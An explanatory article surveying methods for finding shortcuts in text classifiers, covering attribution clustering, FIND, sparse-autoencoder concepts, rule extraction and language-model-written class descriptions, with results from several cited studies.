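The first test used short film reviews with the planted token-in-context shortcut, in which CLASS_0 or CLASS_1 determined the label only if the token COMMON was also present. Other reviews contained just one of the three tokens and kept their original label, so no single token reliably indicated a class. A ranked list could have included COMMON and CLASS_0 without showing that they determined the label only when they appeared together.

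Clustering by gradient norm perfectly grouped the 227 reviews with the planted pair, whether Ebert and colleagues formed three clusters or twenty. Clustering by PMI with the predicted class put 226 of them in one cluster, but only 22% of the reviews in that cluster contained the pair.

Attributions were not essential for this test, however. BERT passes a summary vector of each text to its classification layer, and clustering these vectors also isolated the planted reviews perfectly. The difference appeared with real reviews from IMDB. These are the five clusters that the attributions produced for 2,500 reviews classified as negative:

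| Share of reviews | Tokens with the highest average scores |
|---|---|
| 71% | terrible, horrible, boring, recommend, dull |
| 8% | worst, terrible, avoid, bad, horrible |
| 8% | bad, horrible, acting, worst, recommend |
| 6% | awful, worst, avoid, bad, terrible |
| 5% | 10, 4, 3, /, 2 |

The last row is easy to notice, though its tokens might never have reached the top of a list for the whole class. Almost every review in that cluster contained a rating. The best cluster from BERT's summary vectors contained 47% of all the reviews, and only 12% of those had a rating. With twenty clusters, the summary vectors produced a group in which 94% of the reviews had a rating, but it contained only 21% of the reviews with a rating, compared with 47% for the attributions. Results from the summary vectors therefore depend much more on the number of clusters, which a developer has to choose without knowing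 what patterns are there.

A cluster's size is a poor estimate of how common a pattern is. Half of the reviews with a rating were outside the rating cluster, mostly because their five highest-scoring tokens included at most one digit. BERT may have relied on other words in those reviews, or the gradient norm may have scored the digits too low. The large first cluster probably doesn't represent a single pattern, because k-means assigns every text to a cluster, even reviews that have few high-scoring words in common with others.

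### "Redirect talk" and puzzling errors

Ebert and colleagues found another pattern in the toxicity data without clustering it first. They plotted the vectors of 10,000 Wikipedia comments with t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together on a flat map. One dense patch contained only non-toxic comments. They picked a point near its centre and looked up its nearest neighbours, and all of these began with "redirect talk:" followed by a title.

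Software generated these comments. They made up almost 1% of the training data and more than 1% of the test data, so they slightly inflate the test accuracy without showing that the classifier can recognise polite language. PMI did not link either word on its own to the non-toxic class, and BERT's summary vectors did not group the comments together. Ebert and colleagues infer from the attributions that BERT uses the template as strong evidence. This inference is likely but unconfirmed, because they didn't report a test with the prefix removed.

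The same kind of map can reveal different uses of one word. Among 487 test comments containing "gay", some groups of non-toxic comments also had words such as "homosexual" or "LGBT" among their five highest-scoring tokens. BERT had apparently learned that such discussions are harmless. A developer adding harmless examples of "gay" to the training data should therefore look for other contexts.

Nearest neighbours can also help explain a single error. Ebert and colleagues sampled 200 misclassified comments and found 28 whose predictions made no sense from the text alone. To look for a possible reason for each, they retrieved the five closest training comments labelled with the class BERT had predicted. One harmless comment ended in a stray "ck". Its neighbours contained swear words broken up with punctuation to get past filters, which left "ck" as a separate token.

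| Vectors used to find neighbours | Errors explained, out of 28 |
|---|---|
| Attributions | 22 |
| PMI | 20 |
| Average word embedding | 9 |
| BERT's summary vector | 6 |

Attributions lead PMI by two comments, a difference that Ebert and colleagues say may not be significant. Deciding which errors are puzzling and which reasons are good is also subjective. The comparison favours vectors that emphasise individual words, but it gives little reason to prefer attributions to a corpus statistic such as PMI for this purpose.

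These vectors ignore word order, so they can't reveal a rule that depends on it. If two tokens are always present and whichever comes first determines the class, both classes will have a cluster with the same two tokens. The vectors also omit text length and word position, so shortcuts based on either would remain hidden however many clusters the developer formed.

### Letting people switch patterns off

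*FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) combined finding shortcuts with removing them by grouping phrases according to the part of the classifier that responds to them. It used small convolutional networks, which scan a text through short windows. Each network had 30 internal features, and each feature responded to certain phrases of two, three or four words.

FIND uses LRP to trace every feature back to the words that activate it, and shows the resulting phrases as a word cloud. Ten online workers then judge which class the cloud fits, if any. If the majority choice differs from the class that the feature supports in the network, FIND disables the feature:

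p = softmax((W ⊙ Q)f + b)

Here f contains the values of the 30 features, W their weights for each class, and b a constant for each class. Q has the same shape as W, with a column of zeros for each disabled feature and ones everywhere else. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The last layer is then retrained on the original data, while the rest of the network stays fixed.

This worked well for the atheism and Christianity newsgroup posts, where the word clouds for atheism were full of people's names. Following the workers' votes, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues disabled about 14 of the 30 features. The F1 score fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on newsgroup posts but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on websites about the same two subjects, because the names had helped only with the newsgroup posts.

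The results for gender bias were mixed. One classifier distinguished surgeons from nurses by their biographies. Disabling about 11 features reduced its gap in false positives between men and women from 0.250 to 0.163, and its gap in false negatives from 0.338 to 0.149. But for a classifier of abusive language, following the workers' votes increased the bias. Many features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, and the workers kept these because they fit the class "abusive". One annotator then disabled every feature that involved gender words, 18 of the 30 on average. This reduced most of the bias measures but lowered F1 on the original data by 4 percentage points.

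A single feature may combine a shortcut with real evidence, so people can see the right phrases in its word cloud and still make the wrong decision. The method also becomes laborious for larger models. BERT's smaller version has 768 features before its final layer, so collecting ten judgements per feature would take 7,680 answers for one classifier. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest instead disabling attention heads, which are larger and fewer, but did not test this.

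### Separating shortcuts from real evidence

Wang and colleagues designed their comparison of datasets and their synonym test to leave fewer decisions to people. They start from pooled attention scores and subtract a penalty for rare words:

adjusted score = log(pooled score) − λ / log(1 + c)

Here c is the number of times the word occurs, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To evaluate the 50 highest-ranked words after each step, three online workers per word read sample sentences and answered whether the word determines the sentiment. If it didn't, the word counted as a shortcut.

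| Reviews | Shortcuts after pooling | After comparing datasets | After the synonym test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Kitchen products | 78% | 100% | 100% |

The synonym test contributed most for films and Yelp. Replacing attention with IG in the first step gave similar final results (34% for films and 60% for Yelp), so IG can be good enough when later steps filter the list.

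These percentages don't measure how much the classifier depends on the words. The workers judged only whether a word expresses sentiment, and "Cuisinart" doesn't. When Wang and colleagues masked the confirmed shortcuts during training, the kitchen classifier's accuracy rose from 71.5% to 72.8% on film reviews and from 98.2% to 98.6% on electronics reviews. These small gains suggest that the shortcuts had done limited harm, or that the classifier found substitutes for them.

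Their test on biographies had a clearer answer. The training data contained very few female surgeons and male physicians, so gender words predicted the occupation. Six of the ten highest-ranked words were on an existing list of twelve gender words, and nine of the twelve appeared in the top 50. Masking gender words during training reduced the accuracy gap between men and women from 5.5 to 0.9 percentage points. The gap narrowed because accuracy for women fell from 99.5% to 92.4%, while accuracy for men fell only slightly.

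### Tracing a pattern to the training texts

A word's attribution in a test text doesn't show where the classifier learned to use that word. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues look for the source in the training data in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021). They first rank the training texts by their influence on a prediction, an estimate of how much the prediction would change if a training text had counted for more. They then score the words within the most and least influential texts and tally the top word from each text to get a short list of words for the original prediction.

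They tested this on 100 IMDB reviews that all contained a rating. First they checked that their BERT classifier really used the ratings. Removing them changed 9% of the predictions, and replacing each with its opposite, such as 9 for 1, changed 34%. This is the direct evidence that a cluster of digits can't provide, although it comes from a different classifier. They then counted how often a number from 1 to 10 was among the five words that each method ranked highest:

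| Method | Reviews with a number in the top five |
|---|---|
| Influential training texts, all words counted equally | 0% |
| Gradient in the test review | 64% |
| IG in the test review | 78% |
| Influence combined with the gradient | 98% |
| Influence combined with IG | 78% |

The combination helped the gradient method a lot but did not help IG. All the test reviews contained the shortcut, so the experiment shows how well the methods find a pattern when the developer already has texts that contain it. Pezeshkpour and colleagues say the biggest caveat to their approach is that it needs a good validation set.

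Their method can also reveal patterns that no word list would contain. They examined a BERT classifier that answers yes-or-no questions about a passage. For questions of the form "Is X the same as Y?", the most influential training texts often had the same form. Rewording the question without changing its meaning changed 10% of the answers. Asking whether X is different from Y should have reversed every answer, but it reversed only 23%. The classifier seems to respond to the question's form in a way that doesn't match its meaning.

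In another case, they found suspicious words in a classifier of toxic tweets and masked them. Masking "white" changed 33.3% of the predictions for tweets containing it, and masking an exclamation mark changed 7.6%, compared with 1.8% for a random word.

### Newer ways to divide the data

Clustering attributions alone can put very different cases in one group because their scores happen to match. In *CohEx*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) aim for groups, which they call cohorts, whose members have similar features as well as similar attributions. They also object to computing the attributions once and averaging them afterwards. SHAP, for example, compares each case with background data, so cases outside a cohort can influence the explanation of cases inside it.

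CohEx starts with random cohorts and recomputes each case's attributions using only its cohort as background. It then adjusts the cohorts to reduce the average squared distance between each case's attributions and its cohort's average, and repeats both steps until the result stops improving. On bicycle rental data, this distance was 0.32, compared with 0.48 when the attributions stayed fixed.

CohEx's cohorts varied between runs on the same data. Meng and colleagues measured the agreement between runs on a scale where 100% means identical groups and 0% means the agreement expected by chance. CohEx scored 44% on bicycle rentals and 33% on images of handwritten digits, while a method that splits the data with a decision tree scored 100% on both. A developer who finds a suspicious cohort should therefore rerun the procedure to check that it appears again.

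CohEx has been tested on artificial patient records, bicycle rentals and digit images, but not on text. It would need a sensible distance between texts, whereas the digits were already centred and cropped. Recomputing the scores would also make no difference for IG with a fixed reference input, because IG then scores each text independently.

Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *EXPLAINREDUCE*, divide the data by asking which explanations can replace others. They treat each local explanation as a small model that can make predictions for new cases. If S is a selection of these models and ε is the largest acceptable error, then:

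coverage(S, ε) = share of cases for which at least one model in S has an error of at most ε

The program adds one model at a time, choosing the one that most improves coverage, accuracy or a mixture of both. As with LIME's submodular pick, this guarantees at least 63% of the best possible coverage. Each case then belongs to the model that fits it best, which divides the data without a measure of distance. On twelve datasets, about five models often predicted the original classifier's output as well as 500 local explanations.

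All twelve datasets were tables. The closest to text was a spam dataset that describes each of 4,601 emails with 57 numbers. Raw text would be harder, because a LIME model for one review has weights only for the words in that review and is of little use for a review with different words. Maximising coverage could also drop the patterns that make clustering useful. A model for ratings that correctly explains 5% of the reviews adds at most 5 percentage points of coverage, so the program may select a model of ordinary negative words instead.

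### Shortcuts that nobody is looking for

A cluster helps only if someone recognises it as a problem. In a small study by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, nine graduate students looked for words that the researchers had tied to a sentiment in the training reviews. They saw ten misclassified reviews per task and could try out their own inputs. Even though they knew to look for words linked to a label, they identified only 3.7% of the planted words from influential training texts, 31.6% from IG and 47.0% from influence combined with the gradient.

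Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens without such a hint. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some of the classifiers relied on a planted visual signal, and only one of the two groups of participants knew that such signals were possible.

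Participants who did not know about the signal gave the faulty classifiers a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three types of explanation. The explanations made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. Among participants warned about the signal, the median was still 3 with gradient-based attributions. Only a method that tests for a concept chosen by the user lowered it to 2.

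IG attributions also produced false positives, often highlighting a planted tag in an image even when the classifier did not use it. For the dog breeds, the similarity between IG's heat maps and a map of the tag alone averaged 0.77, where anything above 0.75 counts as high. IG's heat maps reproduce the outlines of the image, so this problem may be smaller for text.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. It measures how much explanations of a classifier with a shortcut differ from explanations of one without it. A developer who has only the faulty classifier can't make that comparison.

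With clustering, the developer doesn't have to name the shortcut in advance or happen to open the right text, as the aeroplane padding and "redirect talk" show. The IMDB ratings are a weaker example, since other researchers had already found them by reading reviews. The developer still has to work out why a group of digits or blue borders matters. There seems to be no study like that of Adebayo and colleagues in which people used clusters of text attributions.

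Clustering also needs texts that differ in whether they contain the shortcut. If a shortcut occurs in nearly every text of a class, it will appear in nearly every cluster and look like a normal feature of the class. The texts without it may be too few to form their own cluster. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, had this problem with images when they used SpRAy to sort training examples for methods that correct shortcuts. SpRAy worked poorly when the features were complex or when one group was much smaller than the others, and the smallest groups are often the ones that would expose the shortcut.

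## Can a class description go beyond single words?

Clustering can separate two patterns, but it still describes each group of texts with a list of scored tokens. Such a list only expresses how strongly each word counts for the class on average. A classifier could plausibly learn all of the following patterns, and no word list can state them:

| The pattern depends on | What a classifier could learn | What the word list would contain |
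|---|---|---|
| Word order | In hotel reviews, the part after "but" decides, so "noisy but clean" is positive and "clean but noisy" is negative | "clean" and "noisy", whichever comes last |
| Negation | "No problems" is praise | "problems" as evidence for the positive class |
| Position | "Dear" indicates a letter if it is the first word | "dear" with a middling score |
| Text length | Messages of under five words are spam | whatever words are common in short messages |
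| Two senses | "Charge" indicates a billing complaint, except in "the phone won't charge" | one score for "charge" |
| Combination | "Verify" and "password" indicate phishing only when they occur together | both words, as if each were suspicious alone |

*Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (Qu, Guo and Wang, 2025) gives a real example of negation. It mentions an earlier study in which "problems" predicted positive sentiment, and it points to expressions like "no problems".

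### Phrases and pairs of words

The simplest unit larger than a word is a phrase. Adding up the attributions of neighbouring words gives the phrase a score and preserves completeness. In the classifier F = 2g − 3gn, the phrase "not good" scores −1, which equals the classifier's output. But in a list of fixed phrases, "not good" and "not very good" are unrelated entries, and the list misses interactions between words at opposite ends of a text.

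An interaction score covers those cases. It measures what two words v and w contribute together beyond their separate effects:

I(v, w) = F(both) − F(only v) − F(only w) + F(neither)

For "good" and "not", this gives −1 − 2 − 0 + 0 = −3, the coefficient of the product in F. Averaging the score over all texts that contain both words would give a pooled score for the pair. However, a text with 40 different words has 780 pairs, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 50 million, so most pairs would have very few texts to average over, or none.

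In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model on six two-class tasks, including sentiment, toxicity and sarcasm. For each task, they searched all pairs of reasonably common words for the pair whose presence or absence best predicted the model's decisions. Predictions from the chosen pairs matched the model's decisions on 65.8% of new texts on average. Always predicting the more common class would have matched them on 50.0% to 57.2%, depending on the task.

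### If-then rules

A rule can state a combination directly: if a message contains "verify" and "password", it is phishing. Anchor finds such rules for single texts, and GLocalX, which Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues (2021) introduced in *GLocalX*, merges local rules into a description of the whole classifier:

1. Treat each local rule as a rule set of its own.
2. Sort all pairs of rule sets by similarity.
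3. Merge the most similar pair that passes a quality test on a sample of the data. The test, the Bayesian information criterion, rewards accuracy and penalises complexity.
4. Replace the pair with the merged set, and repeat until no merger passes.
5. Discard the rules that agree least with the classifier.

For example, the word pairs "refund" and "late", and "refund" and "broken", might both indicate a complaint. A merged rule that requires only "refund" is shorter and covers more texts, but it may also cover "Thanks for the quick refund". The quality test determines whether the simplification is worth such errors.

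*Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?* (2025) counts GLocalX among the widely used rule extractors. However, Setzu and colleagues define it for tabular data, where most rules set limits on the same few features, such as age or loan amount. Two rules about texts may have no words in common, which leaves GLocalX little to merge.

GELPE, another rule extractor, avoids this by collecting the locally important words and fitting one decision tree to them. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) tested it on Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard, two language models that label prompts as harmful or harmless. Over seven collections of prompts, the rules matched 22% to 71% of Granite Guardian's decisions and 61% to 99% of LlamaGuard's. Even the better figures can mislead. On one collection, the rules matched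 LlamaGuard on 63% of prompts but had an F1 score of only 0.08, so they seem to have identified hardly any of the prompts that LlamaGuard labelled harmful.

### Topics

Chan, Nonato and colleagues (2020), in *MELODY*, recommend topics as the unit for text, because "good" and "great" express the same thing but occupy separate places in a word list. A topic would also have gathered the scattered scores of "3", "/" and "10" in film ratings. MELODY arranges the attributions in a matrix with one row per text and one column per topic, scales them to add up to 1, and groups similar rows and similar columns at the same time. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial matrix (the topic names are only for illustration):

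| | Acting | Plot | Price | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Text 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Text 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Text 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The obvious grouping puts texts 1 and 2 with acting and plot, and texts 3 and 4 with price and delivery. The scores in the two groups add up to 0.4 and 0.6. If we rebuild the matrix from these totals and the row and column sums, text 4 gets a score of 0.6 × (0.2/0.6) × (0.2/0.6) ≈ 0.07 for price, although its true score is 0. MELODY searches for a grouping that keeps such errors small without using too many groups.

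The matrix can't contain negative numbers. Chan and colleagues suggest taking absolute values where the sign doesn't matter, but it does matter in a class description. Topics also remain bags of words, so "not excellent" still counts towards the topic that contains "excellent".

### Concepts inside the classifier

Words, phrases and topics describe the input, while a concept is a direction in the classifier's internal activations. By a late layer, those activations may already represent "no problems" as praise. The software library by Poché and colleagues finds concepts in four steps: it splits the network at one layer and records the activations there, learns recurring patterns in them, gives each pattern a readable label, and estimates how much each one contributes to the output.

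A common way to learn the patterns is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that splits activations into many features, of which only a few are active at a time. Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, adapted SAEs to classifiers with a method called ClassifSAE. It uses one vector h per text, taken from the position where the network gathers the information for its decision. The autoencoder converts h into a vector z that is twice as long, and then tries to rebuild h from it:

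z = TopK(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

TopK keeps the ten largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Each entry of z is a feature, and the matching column of W₂ is its direction in the activations.

ClassifSAE makes two additions to this standard design. A small linear classifier sees only a designated subset of the features and learns to reproduce the original classifier's decisions, which pushes the relevant evidence into that subset. There is also a penalty for features that are active too often. In a batch of 500 texts, a feature's 50 highest activations are free, and all its others add to the loss:

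loss = 0.01 × reconstruction loss + 1 × classification loss + 0.01 × activity penalty

After training, each feature in the subset gets a score for each class:

s(feature, class) = average activation in texts of the class / average activation in all texts

Each feature is assigned to the class for which it scores highest. This score measures where a feature occurs, but not whether the classifier uses it. To test whether it does, Le Bail and colleagues set the feature to zero, rebuild h, run the remaining layers and check whether the predicted class changes. They count only texts in which the feature was active, so rare features are not at a disadvantage.

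They tested seven classifiers, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, on four datasets and extracted 20 concepts each time. One of the competing methods was HI-Concept, which explicitly trains its concepts to have a large effect on predictions. Averaged over the seven classifiers, the results were:

| Method | Predictions unchanged after rebuilding h | Predictions changed by removing a feature | Texts in which a feature is active | Coherence |
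|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SAE | 94.9% | 6.9% | 30% | 0.19 |
| ClassifSAE | 96.9% | 13.4% | 9% | 0.41 |
| HI-Concept | 99.2% | 21.0% | 51% | 0.12 |

ClassifSAE divides the classifier's evidence into narrower features than HI-Concept does. Removing one ClassifSAE feature changes 13% of the predictions in 9% of the texts, or roughly 1% of all predictions, compared with about 11% for HI-Concept. Coherence measures how similar the texts that activate a feature are, according to a separate language model. Features with a recognisable subject score higher, so a feature that responds to date lines or very short texts could score badly even if the classifier depends on it.

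*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* pools attributions over SAE features instead of activations. It averages each feature's score over 2,000 film-review sentences. This is the experiment in which the signs of the scores did not match the direction of the features' effects. For its linear classifier, where SHAP and IG give identical scores, the average simplifies to:

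pooled score = weight × (average activation in the 2,000 sentences − average activation in 100 background sentences)

Both samples come from the same mixture of positive and negative sentences, so the difference in brackets should be close to zero and its sign largely due to chance. This probably explains why the pooled scores had a correlation of −0.05 with the direction of the effects, while the weights alone had a correlation of 0.41. Pooling only sentences of one class would make the sign meaningful, because the difference would then compare that class with the whole collection. The result is therefore more a warning about the choice of texts than evidence against signed attributions.

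A second experiment in the same paper tested whether SHAP scores could pick out the features that changed when a sentence was edited. They did fairly well when a clause expressing sentiment was added (0.79, where 0.5 is chance), but hardly better than chance when a sentence's only sentiment word was deleted (0.52). Feature lists may therefore show present evidence better than missing evidence.

### The names of concepts

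Unlike the word "refund", feature 31,936 of an autoencoder needs interpretation. Le Bail and colleagues gave GPT-4 the 20 texts that most activated a feature and asked for keywords, which produced names such as "Cybersecurity-Spam". Such names can be wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature labelled "third-person singular verbs" that did not activate on texts written to match the label. It actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Writing new texts to match a name and checking whether the feature activates on them is a good test because it can expose a name that is plausible but wrong.

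Some features have no clear meaning. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, built a tool that ranks features by the errors they accompany, for example by the share of a feature's texts that are about technology but that the classifier labels as business news. This could reveal causes of errors that a list built from correct predictions misses. Five doctoral students who tried the tool liked the rankings, but some found features they could not interpret, and the tool's short excerpts often lacked the context needed to understand a feature.

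*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that the features also depend on the random seed used to train the autoencoder. Concepts therefore need their own stability check, even when the classifier stays the same.

J-Miner describes a classifier with words from the classifier's own vocabulary. It translates the internal activations at each position in a text into the words they most resemble, and counts a word as active if it comes up at any position. "Worse" and "amazing" can both be active in a review that contains neither. The method then selects the words whose activity differs most between the predicted classes and fits a short rule to them. On five tasks, rules with 16 of these internal words matched 91.6% of the classifier's decisions, whereas rules with 32 words from the texts matched 74.6%. So a list of words from the texts, if kept to an ordinary length, can miss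 a lot of what a classifier does. But an internal "worse" is only a label for a pattern of activations, and a reader may take it too literally.

### Descriptions written by language models

A language model can also turn a word list into sentences. Qu and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell genuine reviews of Chicago hotels from fake ones. They repeated the training on ten splits of the data and kept the 30 words that ranked highly every time. The word "Chicago" was evidence that a review was fake. Language models turned the list into nine statements, including one that fake reviews often use generic terms and prominent place or brand names.

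Qu and colleagues checked the statements by adding them to the prompts of four language models that had to spot fake reviews. The F1 score rose for all four, for example from 0.59 to 0.66 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The statements also helped classifiers on reviews of hotels in other cities, where the word "Chicago" is of little use. But these checks used the true labels, so they only show that the statements describe fake reviews. The linear classifier takes only single words as input, and nothing in that input marks a word as a brand name. Qu and colleagues therefore treat the statements as hypotheses rather than explanations of the classifier.

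Gajcin and colleagues use one language model to propose reasons for and against labeling each prompt "harmful", and another to drop any reason that the most influential words, according to LIME, do not support. For a prompt asking how to cut off the heads of fish for cooking, the explanation was that the model being explained labeled it harmful because it mentioned cutting off heads and contained distressing imagery, despite the culinary context. Another procedure, GloVE, groups similar reasons under a common name and checks that the reasons imply the name, until a short policy remains. Gajcin and colleagues compared their descriptions with the decisions of the model being explained.

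Across the seven collections of prompts, these policies matched an average of 85% of Granite Guardian's decisions, compared with 52% for GELPE's word rules. For LlamaGuard, the word rules matched slightly more decisions (80% against 78%) but had a lower average F1 score (0.60 against 0.81). Checking the names was essential in some cases; without it, agreement with Granite Guardian on one collection fell from 99% to 0%.

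The gain in agreement did not make the policies much more useful to people. Eighteen colleagues each tried to predict ten decisions. Those who had read a policy were right 60% of the time, compared with 58% for those who had read the word rules, a difference that was not significant.

In *Label Forensics*, Du, Yang and colleagues (2025) name the classes used by classifiers that output only labels. They generate sentences, keep those that reliably receive a given label, and ask a language model what the sentences have in common. The classifiers gave the intended label to 92.24% of further sentences generated from the same regions of meaning. This figure doesn't measure how well the names describe the classes, and some names are odd: "brightness, cleanliness" for legitimate messages and "fulfillment, prerequisites" for attempts to bypass a chatbot's safety rules. Someone who knew only these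 names could hardly predict the classifiers' decisions.

Language models could replace the people who make such predictions, but the results are hard to interpret. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), models that knew only the task and the class names already scored above 0.7 on several datasets, and adding explanations helped little. When the class names were hidden, the best "explanation" simply named the predicted class, which does not show how the classifier reached its decision.

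Poché and colleagues recommend testing on more of the classifier's mistakes, and J-Miner's results support this. When Gao and colleagues refitted the weights of J-Miner's rules to the true labels, the rules still matched 88.7% of the classifier's decisions, compared with 88.8% before. Overall agreement was therefore almost the same whether the rules described the classifier or the data. The gap was wider on the 281 texts that the classifier got wrong, where the original rules reproduced 66.2% of the mistakes, the refitted rules 63.7%, and rules based on words in the text 50.9%.

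### When a word list is enough

Units larger than single words have to be named, and this extra step is useful only if the classifier relies on context. For many tasks, single words provide most of the evidence. On the Chicago reviews, the linear classifier reached an F1 score of 0.88 from word counts alone, compared with 0.66 for the best language model with the nine statements. In the SACX study of web registers, a linear classifier came within 3.4 points of the neural one.

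Word lists are also easier to check. A developer can mask "refund" in a thousand emails and measure the effect, but to test "generic terms and brand names" they must first decide what counts as an instance. Better wording also doesn't add evidence. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), rewriting the top-ranked evidence as fluent text hardly helped one language model predict another's answers. Poché and colleagues found that labelling concepts with their top words worked significantly better than using descriptions written by a language model in five of six types of prompt.

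A developer can estimate how much a classifier relies on individual words by training a linear model on word counts to imitate its predictions. If the two models agree on nearly all new texts, including those the classifier gets wrong, a word list is probably sufficient. If they don't, the texts where they disagree are the best place to look for phrases, rules or concepts.
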